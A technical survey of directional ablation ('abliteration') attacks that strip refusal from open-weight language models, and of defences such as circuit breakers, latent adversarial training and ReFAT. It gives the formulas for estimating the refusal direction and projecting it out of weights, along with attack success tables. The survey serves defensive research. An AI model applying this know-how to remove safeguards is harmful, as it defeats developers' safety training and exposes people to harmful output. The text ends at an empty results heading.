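# Making language models' refusals robust to directional ablation

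## How directional ablation removes refusal, and what a defence must do

Before releasing chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, developers give them safety training, which teaches them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Directional ablation undoes the refusing without further training. Someone who has the model's weights measures the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and benign prompts, then removes that difference from the model. The model mostly stops refusing and keeps nearly all of its other abilities. Practitioners call the permanent version, which edits the weights, abliteration.

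Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first described the refusal direction and its removal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The technique spread fast because it requires few resources. Young reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) that a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor are enough, that automated tools carry out the procedure, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts many of the resulting models. Defences began to appear in 2024. Some retrain the model so that it still refuses after the direction is removed, and others edit the weights so that an attacker measures the wrong direction.

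### The direction and the projection

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a running vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each module computes a vector and adds it to the stream. If h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the stream entering layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ are the two modules' outputs, the stream leaving the layer is

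h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Researchers usually look for refusal at the last token of the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

To find the direction, the attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

This is the difference in means. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. Every layer and token position yields its own candidate, so the attacker tries them and keeps the one whose removal most reduces refusals. That vector is what the literature means by "the refusal direction". The removal itself is a projection:

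h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

Here r̂ᵀh is a number, the distance h extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ and subtracting the result from h removes that component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the mean activation is (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for benign ones. Their difference is r = (4, 0), which normalises to r̂ = (1, 0). A harmful prompt with activation (5, 2) has a component of 5 along r̂, so the projection subtracts (5, 0) and leaves (0, 2). The harmful mean moves from (4, 1) to (0, 1), which is the benign mean, while a benign activation of (0.3, 1.4) moves only slightly, to (0, 1.4). On average, the later layers therefore receive the same input for harmful prompts as for benign ones, and they produce an answer.

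The example avoids one complication because the benign mean happens to be zero along r̂. With a harmful mean of (7, 1) and a benign mean of (3, 1), the difference is again (4, 0), but the projection now sets the component along r̂ to zero for both kinds of prompt, three units away from where benign activations normally lie. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw performance drop markedly in early small-scale tests when they zeroed the component. Their projection therefore adds the average benign component back.

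### Why editing the weights has the same effect

The formula above acts on activations, so it has to run every time the model does. The permanent form changes the matrices instead. Whatever a module adds to the stream comes out of a final matrix W, as W multiplied by some internal vector. Abliteration replaces that matrix:

W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying W on the left by I − r̂r̂ᵀ sets its first row to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the module can no longer add anything along r̂, whatever its input.

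The two forms have the same effect because the stream is a sum and projection is linear, so projecting the stream gives the same result as projecting each part and adding the results. Suppose the activation (5, 2) is the sum of an earlier value, (2, 1.5), and a module's output, (3, 0.5). Projecting the total gives (0, 2). Projecting the parts gives (0, 1.5) and (0, 0.5), which also add up to (0, 2). If the attacker edits everything that feeds the stream, including the embedding table that supplies its starting value, the stream never has a component along r̂.

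Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating the direction at run time only if no part of the model can still write along that direction into the residual stream. Some attacks edit a single layer, so other layers can still write along it. Young also points out that some architectures rescale a module's output after the matrix has acted, which lets part of the removed direction back into the stream. Where the equivalence holds, the attacker gets an ordinary weight file that anyone can download and run without special code, which is a large part of why abliterated models circulate so easily.

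### The effect on undefended models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found such a direction in every one. Removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The second result suggests that the direction drives refusal and does not merely accompany it. But it may not account for all refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

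Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, measured three released chat models, none with an added defence, before and after abliteration. MMLU is a multiple-choice examination in general knowledge and reasoning.

| Undefended model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100% | 20.7% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
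| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9 | 59.6 |

Directional ablation lowered the refusal rate by roughly 80 percentage points and the examination score by less than two. A judge model rated every reply coherent before and after ablation.

These models are old and small. Some newer models resist better, but a developer cannot count on newer safety training alone to close the gap. Young attacked five pairs of models from several families, each pair consisting of an earlier and a later release from the same family, with the same prompts and nominal search budget. After direction-based removal, the newer releases' refusal rates were between 1 point lower and 37 points higher than their predecessors'. The increase clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs only in the OLMo family.

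*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. It compared Llama and Qwen models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, with their safeguards intact and with them removed. It scored each model by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on a proxy test of dangerous knowledge. The gap between the two versions grew with scale, as one would expect if larger models know more that refusal was holding back.

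### The threat model

The defender can train or edit the model however it likes before release, but has no control over copies afterwards. The attacker then has the weights and a collection of prompts. The threat model in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker unlimited offline computing time. The attacker can vary the layer and strength of the ablation, discard failed attempts without anyone seeing them, and keep one that works.

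A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and replies, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies that other people run from published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that a user who holds the model can trivially switch off a filter, since the filter is a separate program. The paper also contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights are public and are downloaded more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study open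 weights to find flaws in similar closed models.

The defender's only remaining protection is what it can build into the weights. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or it can try to make refusal hard to remove. Defences against directional ablation take the second approach and leave the knowledge in the model.

Researchers mostly agree on this outline but make slightly different assumptions about the attacker. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, assume an attacker who knows which defence the developer used and adapts to it, and who can read the weights and alter activations at will but does not fine-tune the model. Harmful fine-tuning, or training the model on examples of compliance, is a separate threat, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough of it will undo any model's safeguards. The argument for excluding it is that most people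 who remove refusals use ready-made abliteration tools because they are easy to use. That seems true of current practice, but with fine-tuning excluded, a successful defence makes refusals harder to remove without making removal impossible.

Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks the original, undefended weights. *Fool's Gold* (2026) makes the same assumption and calls this setting a "first release", meaning that no undefended version of the model is public. If one were public, the defence would be nearly pointless, because an attacker could simply abliterate that version instead. Most published experiments harden models like Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, whose undefended versions anyone can download. They are best read as tests of a defence that a developer would apply before releasing a model. A platform that hardens a checkpoint already in circulation benefits much less.

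### What counts as success

A defence must keep the model refusing harmful requests after an attacker has removed the refusal direction. To stay useful, the model must also keep answering benign requests and remain about as capable as before. Researchers measure defences against these requirements, and several of the measures are easy to misread.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers harmfully, according to a judge model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that this rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. They made 96 differently edited copies of Llama-3.1-8B and counted a request as a success if any copy answered it harmfully. Under that rule, ablation raised the undefended model's rate from 7% to 97% on HarmBench, a standard set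 of harmful requests. The rule suits an attacker who can try all the copies in parallel, but the result is not comparable with a rate from a single edited model.

Other papers report a harm score, a classifier's rating from 0 to 1 of how fully a reply complies with a harmful request, and average it over many replies. Unlike a yes-or-no judgement, this score distinguishes partial from full compliance.

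Older work and most abliteration tools detect refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", rather than by using a judge. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, reached 0.61, and judges fine-tuned from language models reached about 0.81. In Young's own experiments, phrase counts differed from WildGuard's verdicts by an average of 7 points per model, with no consistent direction to the error. A difference of a few points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better if it was measured by phrase matching.

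None of these numbers can stand alone, because all of them reward a model for being broken. A harm classifier asks whether a reply helps with the harmful request. Gibberish does not help, and neither does a change of subject or a refusal of everything, so each scores as safe. Brugere and colleagues found this happening in published defences:

- AMRA, a weight edit that disguises the refusal direction, brought the harm score of Gemma-2-2B down to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's replies answered the question asked.
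- Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training, brought Llama-3.2-1B down to 0.003, and that model refused 86% of benign requests.

On harm alone both would have ranked above defences that left a working model behind.

A fair test needs to measure quality as well as harm. Over-refusal is the share of benign requests that the model refuses, and its test sets mostly use questions that only sound dangerous, like how to kill a frozen computer process. Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, without loops, broken-off fragments or gibberish. Brugere and colleagues add directness, the share of replies that address the question. To measure ability, most papers compare the defended model's MMLU score with the undefended model's.

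The attacker also needs the model to stay coherent, since damaging a model badly enough stops it refusing but also makes it useless. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore count only ablations that leave at least 70% of replies coherent, and from these choose the one that removes the most refusal. The 70% threshold is a matter of judgement, and a stricter one makes every defence look better because it excludes attacks that some attackers would accept.

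A model may also comply with a harmful request without being able to help. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. An attack success rate measures how often the model complies and is a weaker guide to how much harm its answers could do.

### Old direction or new direction

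A refusal direction is specific to a model's weights. After a defender changes the weights, the direction measured on the undefended model may no longer be the one that controls refusal, and a test that still uses it can make the defence look far more robust than it is.

In the example, suppose a defence moves the harmful mean from (4, 1) to (0, 5) while the benign mean stays at (0, 1). Removing the old direction, (1, 0), changes neither mean, because both have a first coordinate of zero. The model refuses as before, and the defence appears perfect. But an attacker who repeats the measurement on the defended model gets r = (0, 4) and can bring the two means together again by removing the second coordinate instead of the first.

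Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training shifted refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions. An attacker needs no unusual step to estimate the new direction, because in a first release the defended weights are the only ones available. Muhamed and colleagues write r̂ for the reference direction the defender measured and d̂ for the attacker's estimate on the released model. Yu and colleagues recompute the direction for every training batch so that it follows the weights as they change.

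A defence must do more than move the refusal signal, because an attacker can re-estimate its direction. One option is to train the model to refuse based on differences between harmful and benign activations that remain after the projection. In the original example, the projection changed the harmful activation from (5, 2) to (0, 2), which still differs from the benign mean of (0, 1), so a model trained to use that difference could continue to refuse. Another option is to change the activations so that the difference in means either gives a direction that can be removed without affecting refusal or shrinks until it carries little information about refusal.

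A defence faces a harder test when the attacker does more to re-measure the refusal direction in the defended model. The weakest attacker repeats the original calculation on the defended weights. A stronger one uses different prompts, another layer or another token position, or measures again after each removal to see what remains. The strongest drops the difference in means and searches for whichever direction best suppresses refusal in the defended model. Brugere and colleagues' evaluation covers seven defences and eight models, but it does not include this strongest attacker, and the prompts used to compute its attacks largely overlap with those used to train their own defence.

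## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training under ablation

Circuit breakers help somewhat against ablation, and latent adversarial training hardly helps at all. Later papers on ablation often use both as baselines. Circuit breakers date from June 2024. Latent adversarial training is older, but the form those papers usually test dates from July 2024. The 2024 versions of both methods were meant to stop jailbreaks in general, meaning any trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Both train on the model's activations instead of on a collection of known tricks, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also stop an attacker who edits activations.

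### Circuit breakers

A safety-trained model can still write harmful text if something bypasses its refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore left refusal mostly alone and tried to disrupt the harmful text itself. Their method, also known as representation rerouting, changes the model so that its activations on harmful content point in a different direction than before. If an attack does start a harmful reply, the reply should become nonsense.

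The training data come in two sets. One holds harmful content. The other, the retain set, holds ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses, examples of refusals. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, which stays frozen, and h the activation at the same place in the copy under training. The losses are

rerouting loss (harmful content) = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

retain loss (retain set) = ‖h₀ − h‖

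total loss = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because of the maximum, the loss stops falling once the vectors reach a right angle. The constant α sets the overall scale. Training step t runs up to a total of T, so the weight starts entirely on rerouting and ends evenly divided between the two losses. If harmful text used to produce the activation (5, 2), training might move it to (−2, 5), at right angles to the original, which would reduce the rerouting loss from 1 to 0. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

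There is a decent argument that circuit breakers should survive ablation. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from some training examples but kept the harmful replies, so that training covered the states a model enters once refusal has failed. Ablation puts the model in that kind of state by removing refusal, so the circuit breaker should trip when the model begins to comply.

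But the adapters can reroute harmful content only if they respond to it differently from benign content, and during training they could always use the component along the refusal direction to distinguish the two. If they came to depend on that component, ablating it disables both the refusal and the circuit breaker. The retain set may make this worse because it keeps the model's activations on refused requests close to their original values, which probably leaves the original refusal direction in use.

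Zou and colleagues tested one related attack. They computed a direction at each layer from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then added a multiple of it to the outputs of ten layers. On Llama-3-8B, this succeeded for 91.2% of requests before circuit breaking and 8.7% after. The result is encouraging, but the other layers could still write refusal back into the residual stream, which full ablation prevents. Some of the paper's other figures proved too optimistic. An attack on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, succeeded less than 16% of the time in the original tests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised that to 100% with a few simple changes.

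### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to behave well under the attack. In latent adversarial training, the attack changes the model's activations rather than the prompt. Early forms were designed only to make the correct reply unlikely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, designed the attack to produce a specific harmful reply.

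Each training example consists of a harmful prompt, a harmful reply y⁻ and a refusal y⁺. With h as the activations on the prompt, the method first looks for the perturbation δ that best elicits the harmful reply:

minimise over δ: −log P(y⁻ | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y⁺ | h + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

It then holds δ fixed and updates the model's weights θ to refuse anyway:

minimise over θ: −log P(y⁺ | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y⁻ | h + δ)) + benign loss

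The benign loss is computed without perturbation and keeps ordinary replies unchanged. The search for δ takes several gradient steps and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the limit ε. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning. Their own defence, ReFAT, avoids most of this extra computation.

Ablation is a perturbation of the activations, since projecting out r̂ means adding −r̂r̂ᵀh. The search in latent adversarial training can therefore choose it. If removing the refusal direction is the best way to elicit harmful output, the search should often find something close to it, and the model would then have been trained to refuse without the direction.

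The search limits both the size and the location of perturbations, which weakens this argument. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, ablation moves a harmful activation from (5, 2) to (0, 2), a shift of length 5. If ε were 2, no perturbation in training could bring the first coordinate below 3, so the model would never have to refuse without it. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb only four evenly spaced layers, and only at the tokens of the prompt. The layers in between can repair the damage, so the model could learn to withstand these perturbations by writing the same refusal signal back more strongly. A stronger signal along the same direction would not help against ablation, which removes it at every layer and every token, including those of the reply.

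Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training against six attacks that work through the text of the prompt or the reply, but not against ablation. It defended well against the attacks they tested. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%.

### Results with two different directions

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran that test on both methods in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, while evaluating their own later defence, DeepRefusal. They used 500 harmful requests and ablated each defended model twice, once with a refusal direction estimated on the defended model itself and once with the direction from the undefended model. The table gives the attack success rates.

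| Model | Training | Direction from the attacked model | Direction from the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Undefended | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | More refusal training | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 1.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Undefended | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | More refusal training | 73.3% | 20.7% |
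| Llama-2-7B | Circuit breakers | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-7B | Undefended | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-7B | More refusal training | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Circuit breakers | 39.5% | 27.8% |

Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers complies with 1.2% of the requests when the ablated direction is re-estimated on the defended model, but with 48.0% when the direction estimated before the defence is ablated instead. So a single direction still controlled much of the model's safe behaviour, and the difference in means on the defended model failed to find it. Testers should still re-estimate the direction, but a low attack success rate with the new estimate can mean either that safety no longer depends on any one direction or that the estimate missed the direction that matters.

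The table also shows the opposite mistake. On Llama-2-7B, further refusal training without protection against ablation lowers the success rate of ablating the old direction from 90.4% to 20.7%, but ablating the re-estimated direction still succeeds 73.3% of the time.

The old direction is mainly useful as a diagnostic, since an attacker in a first release cannot measure it, while the developer has both models and can easily run the comparison. If ablating the old direction still works on the defended weights, an attacker who searches those weights more thoroughly may find it or something near it. More thorough attacks seem to get further, since Brugere and colleagues cite one that breaks circuit breakers by removing several directions, when removing just one does not.

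It therefore seems fairest to judge a defence by the higher of its two figures. For circuit breakers, the higher figure is 48.0% on Llama-3-8B, 66.0% on Llama-2-7B and 39.5% on Gemma-7B. Circuit breakers thus cut the attack's success by between a quarter and a half compared with the undefended models.

### Whether refusal survives in the circuit-breaker models

Even the 1.2% may not reflect surviving refusals. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, also re-estimated the direction on circuit-breaker models and found no benefit from circuit breakers. After ablation, Llama-3-8B's refusal score (higher means more refusal) was 5.54 with circuit breakers and 5.69 without. Gemma-2-9B's scores were −16.02 and −16.01.

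Both results could be right. Truong's scores look like log-odds that a reply opens with a refusal. If so, they would miss a circuit breaker that takes effect later. Ablation may then have removed refusal from Llama-3-8B as usual, and Xie and colleagues may have recorded few successes because the replies broke down after they had started. Xie and colleagues note that circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish. A developer might accept that outcome, but given the 48.0% figure, the breakdown does not seem dependable.

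It is less clear why the circuit breaker would stop one ablation and not the other. Rerouting may change activations on harmful prompts as well as harmful replies. The difference in means on the defended model would then mix that change with the refusal signal. Ablating this mixed direction could leave part of the safe behaviour in place, or damage the model enough to spoil its answers. Success rates alone cannot separate these explanations, but a coherence score for the ablated models would help.

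### Latent adversarial training in other tests

Xie and colleagues found that latent adversarial training gave almost no protection against ablation. The defended model's 1.5-point difference from the undefended Llama-3-8B is within sampling error for 500 requests. The defended model resisted every prefilling attempt, so robustness to one strong attack was little evidence of robustness to ablation.

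Yu and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, also on Llama-3-8B. Ablation succeeded on 45.0% of requests after latent adversarial training, compared with 53.3% for the undefended model and 50.8% after plain refusal training. With 400 requests, the 8-point drop from the undefended model is probably real, but it is small. Yu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model with this method, so they tested one released by Sheshadri and colleagues, whose training data differ from those of the other defences in the comparison. Their 53.3% for the undefended model is far below the 92.5% that Xie and colleagues report for the same model. Yu and colleagues used different requests, averaged the verdicts of three judge models, and added the average benign component back after the projection. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, so success rates can be safely compared only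 within each paper.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how the training changes the refusal direction. They applied the older, untargeted form to Llama-2-7B, perturbing only the fourth layer, and compared it with adversarial training on the input embeddings. The next table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after ablation, so higher is better.

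| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the undefended model | Direction from the latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |

Latent adversarial training made the refusal signal more concentrated, contrary to the expectation that its perturbations would scatter the signal over many directions. Two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with about 54% in the undefended model. This gives an attacker a cleaner estimate of the refusal direction, and the direction from the latent-trained model was the most damaging one to ablate in all three models.

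Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction. The 95% confidence intervals around 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the training did not help.

When its own refusal direction is ablated, the model trained with embedding adversarial training still refuses 38.1% of requests, more than the latent-trained model. Yu and colleagues found a similar ordering on Llama-3-8B, where ablation succeeded 36.5% of the time against a method that perturbs embeddings and 45.0% of the time against latent adversarial training. But the embedding-trained model refuses only 13.7% of requests when the direction comes from the latent-trained model. Testing it with its own direction therefore overstated its robustness, as with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B.

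### Effects on ability, and a probable copying error

Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers lower Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 75.44 to 42.84. They suggest that the nonsense outputs cause the drop. But the 42.84 is probably a mistake, because their MMLU and GSM8K scores for Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers match those for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers to two decimal places.

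| Source | Model with circuit breakers | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 58.82 | 42.84 |
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 58.82 | 42.84 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| Zou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 44.1 |
| Truong | Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 70.8 |

The repeated pair of values fits the original results for Mistral-7B but is far from those for Llama-3-8B. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K. Truong measured a loss of 0.9 points on MMLU and a slight gain on GSM8K. The two Llama-3 entries, and the claim that circuit breaking ruins the model's arithmetic, are therefore unreliable for comparing later defences with circuit breakers.

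Latent adversarial training seems to reduce general capability. Three papers measured MMLU on Llama-3-8B, and each found a loss of about two points. Xie and colleagues also report that the GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 60.4. The evidence on over-refusal conflicts. Xie and colleagues found that the latent-trained model refused 28.5% of 200 harmless prompts and the circuit-breaker model 16.5%. Yu and colleagues used a different set of harmless prompts and found that the latent-trained model answered 98.0%, slightly more than the undefended model.

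## Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT)

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. Latent adversarial training instead has to search for a damaging perturbation, and the search can miss the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues, who call this direction the "refusal feature", introduced ReFAT in 2024 as the first defence to train a model with the direction removed. They mainly wanted a low-compute defence against jailbreak prompts, so much of their argument concerns prompts, and ablation is only one of the five attacks they test.

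### From jailbreak prompts to the refusal direction

Adversarial training against jailbreak prompts takes a lot of compute because the defender has to find the prompts. GCG, a well-known automatic attack, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of odd tokens to append to a request, and a defender who trains against it must repeat the search as the model changes. Yu and colleagues argue that if jailbreak prompts work by lowering the activation along the refusal direction, a defender can lower it directly, without searching for jailbreak prompts. They also argue that if this does about as much damage as any perturbation could, a model that withstands it should withstand other attacks too.

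To test the first premise, they rewrote 400 harmful requests with GCG and three other attacks. In PAIR a second language model keeps revising the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates that people wrote. They kept the rewrites that succeeded and computed the average movement in the residual stream at each layer:

shift = mean(successful rewrites) − mean(the same requests, unmodified)

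If a jailbreak resembles ablation, the shift it causes should point against the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the shift did this far more than chance would predict in all but the earliest layers. But the match is only partial. In Yu and colleagues' ICLR 2025 version, the cosine scale ends at 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and at 0.8 for Gemma. At a cosine of 0.5, a harmful activation at (5, 2) in the two-dimensional example might move to (2, 7.2), which is 3 units against the refusal direction and 5.2 units sideways. Jailbreaks therefore lower the refusal signal, but in Llama and Mistral they also change the activations considerably in other ways.

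Later work supports the premise. Xie and colleagues also saw activations move away from the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested six attacks, including the same four, and found that the attacks lowered activation along the refusal direction by up to 83%.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether the lowering is what makes the attacks work. They ran the successful jailbreak prompts again, but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the unmodified harmful requests:

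h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + mean(r̂r̂ᵀh over the unmodified requests)

In the example, (2, 7.2) becomes (4, 7.2) if the harmful average is 4. The success rates of all four attacks collapsed.

Llama-3-8B still answered ordinary prompts when Yu and colleagues held its component along the refusal direction at the harmful level. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, and its MMLU score fell by 0.4 points. It could not have scored that well if it had refused everything. Arditi and colleagues had made models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, so one could object that a high component forces a refusal whatever the prompt, but these scores are evidence against that. Yu and colleagues did not run the closest control, which would have been benign requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers.

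### Is the removal close to the worst case?

The second premise has much weaker support. For each request that a model refused, Yu and colleagues added a unit vector to the residual stream and measured how far it shifted the model from refusing towards complying. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors on this measure. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked high, and they concluded that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation.

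Beating 99 random vectors shows that the refusal direction does much more damage than chance, but not that no other direction does much more damage still. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The best of 99 reaches about 0.04. If a small perturbation does damage in proportion to its component along the most damaging direction, a vector with a cosine of just 0.1 to that direction would outrank all 99 almost every time, while doing a tenth of the possible damage.

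A comparison with a perturbation found by gradient search would have been far more informative. Coalson and Hong use such a search in their own defence, citing earlier work in which it was better at finding refusal directions than the difference in means. So the difference in means is probably not the worst-case perturbation, even among single directions.

The formulas for this test also contain two apparent slips. The paper defines the safety score as

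z = log P(refusal) / log P(compliance)

Both logarithms are negative, so z gets smaller as refusal becomes more likely, whereas a safety score should get larger. With a refusal probability of 0.9 and a compliance probability of 0.01, z is about 0.02, and swapping the two probabilities raises it to about 44. The formula also adds the refusal direction, although the argument depends on subtracting it. The two errors cancel in the ranking, so the procedure as written would rank the refusal direction highly because it is good at causing refusals. Most likely only the notation is wrong, but there is no public code to confirm this.

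The training method can work even if the worst-case claim is false, because it only needs a perturbation that takes little compute to produce and is damaging enough for the model to learn from. The experiments measure how well the method works.

### The training procedure

ReFAT is ordinary fine-tuning with an intervention on some of the harmful examples. Its loss has three terms, each averaged over the training data:

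loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
 − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request)
 − log P(helpful answer | benign request)

Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so each training step has a 50% chance of removing the direction from the harmful requests in the batch. Training never removes it from benign requests. They also tried 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 best balanced safety on plain requests with safety on adversarial ones. The last term keeps the model useful, since without it the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

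The harmful data were 5,000 requests from the circuit-breaker training set, each paired with a refusal. The benign data were 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for one pass over the data, because further passes led to overfitting and higher attack success. They removed the direction in the last 75% of layers (layer 8 onwards in Llama-3-8B). Removing it in the last 75% or 50% usually gave the most stable training.

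The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT re-estimates it every four steps as the difference in mean activations between 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts. If the model starts to represent harmful requests along a new direction, the next estimate should capture that direction, and ReFAT should then remove it too. To keep refusing, the model has to rely on something that the difference in means does not capture.

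With 32 prompts per class, the estimate of the refusal direction is bound to be noisy. It is hard to say whether the noise hurts training or helps it by exposing the model to a range of nearby directions. When Xie and colleagues developed DeepRefusal, they tried updating the direction during training, found this "very unstable", and fixed the direction in advance instead.

### Subtraction in training, projection in the test

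In training, the loss and the pseudocode subtract the whole mean difference r from a harmful activation, while the attack used in evaluation removes the activation's component along r and adds back the benign average of that component. The next table compares both with ordinary ablation on two harmful activations, for a harmful mean of (7, 1) and a benign mean of (3, 1), so r = (4, 0).

| Operation | (8, 2) becomes | (6, 2) becomes |
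|---|---|---|
| Training: subtract r | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Evaluation: project, then add the benign average | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Ordinary ablation: project | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Subtraction shifts both activations equally, so in training the model keeps some information along the refusal direction that either form of projection would erase. On average, however, the subtraction used in training and the attack used in evaluation both move harmful requests to the benign mean, which makes the evaluation a fairly easy test. Ordinary ablation moves activations to zero along this direction, and benign activations in Llama-3-8B do not lie near zero there.

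The training code may have projected out the refusal direction rather than subtracted it. The conference version by Yu and colleagues says that training leaves out the benign average to save time, which fits projection better than subtraction. Subtraction at every layer would also accumulate, because the residual stream carries each removal forward. If the gap between the means is 4 at two successive layers, subtracting it twice moves the harmful mean from 7 to −1, well past the benign mean of 3. A second projection along the same direction changes nothing. If the code did project, the model trained against something close to ordinary ablation, and the evaluation attack was the one that differed from it.

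The notation also defines the activations only at the last token of the request. Taken literally, both the removal and the attack would leave the refusal signal intact at every other token, where the model could still use it while replying. Abliteration, by contrast, removes the direction from all tokens. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to know which tokens it modifies.

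### Results under ablation

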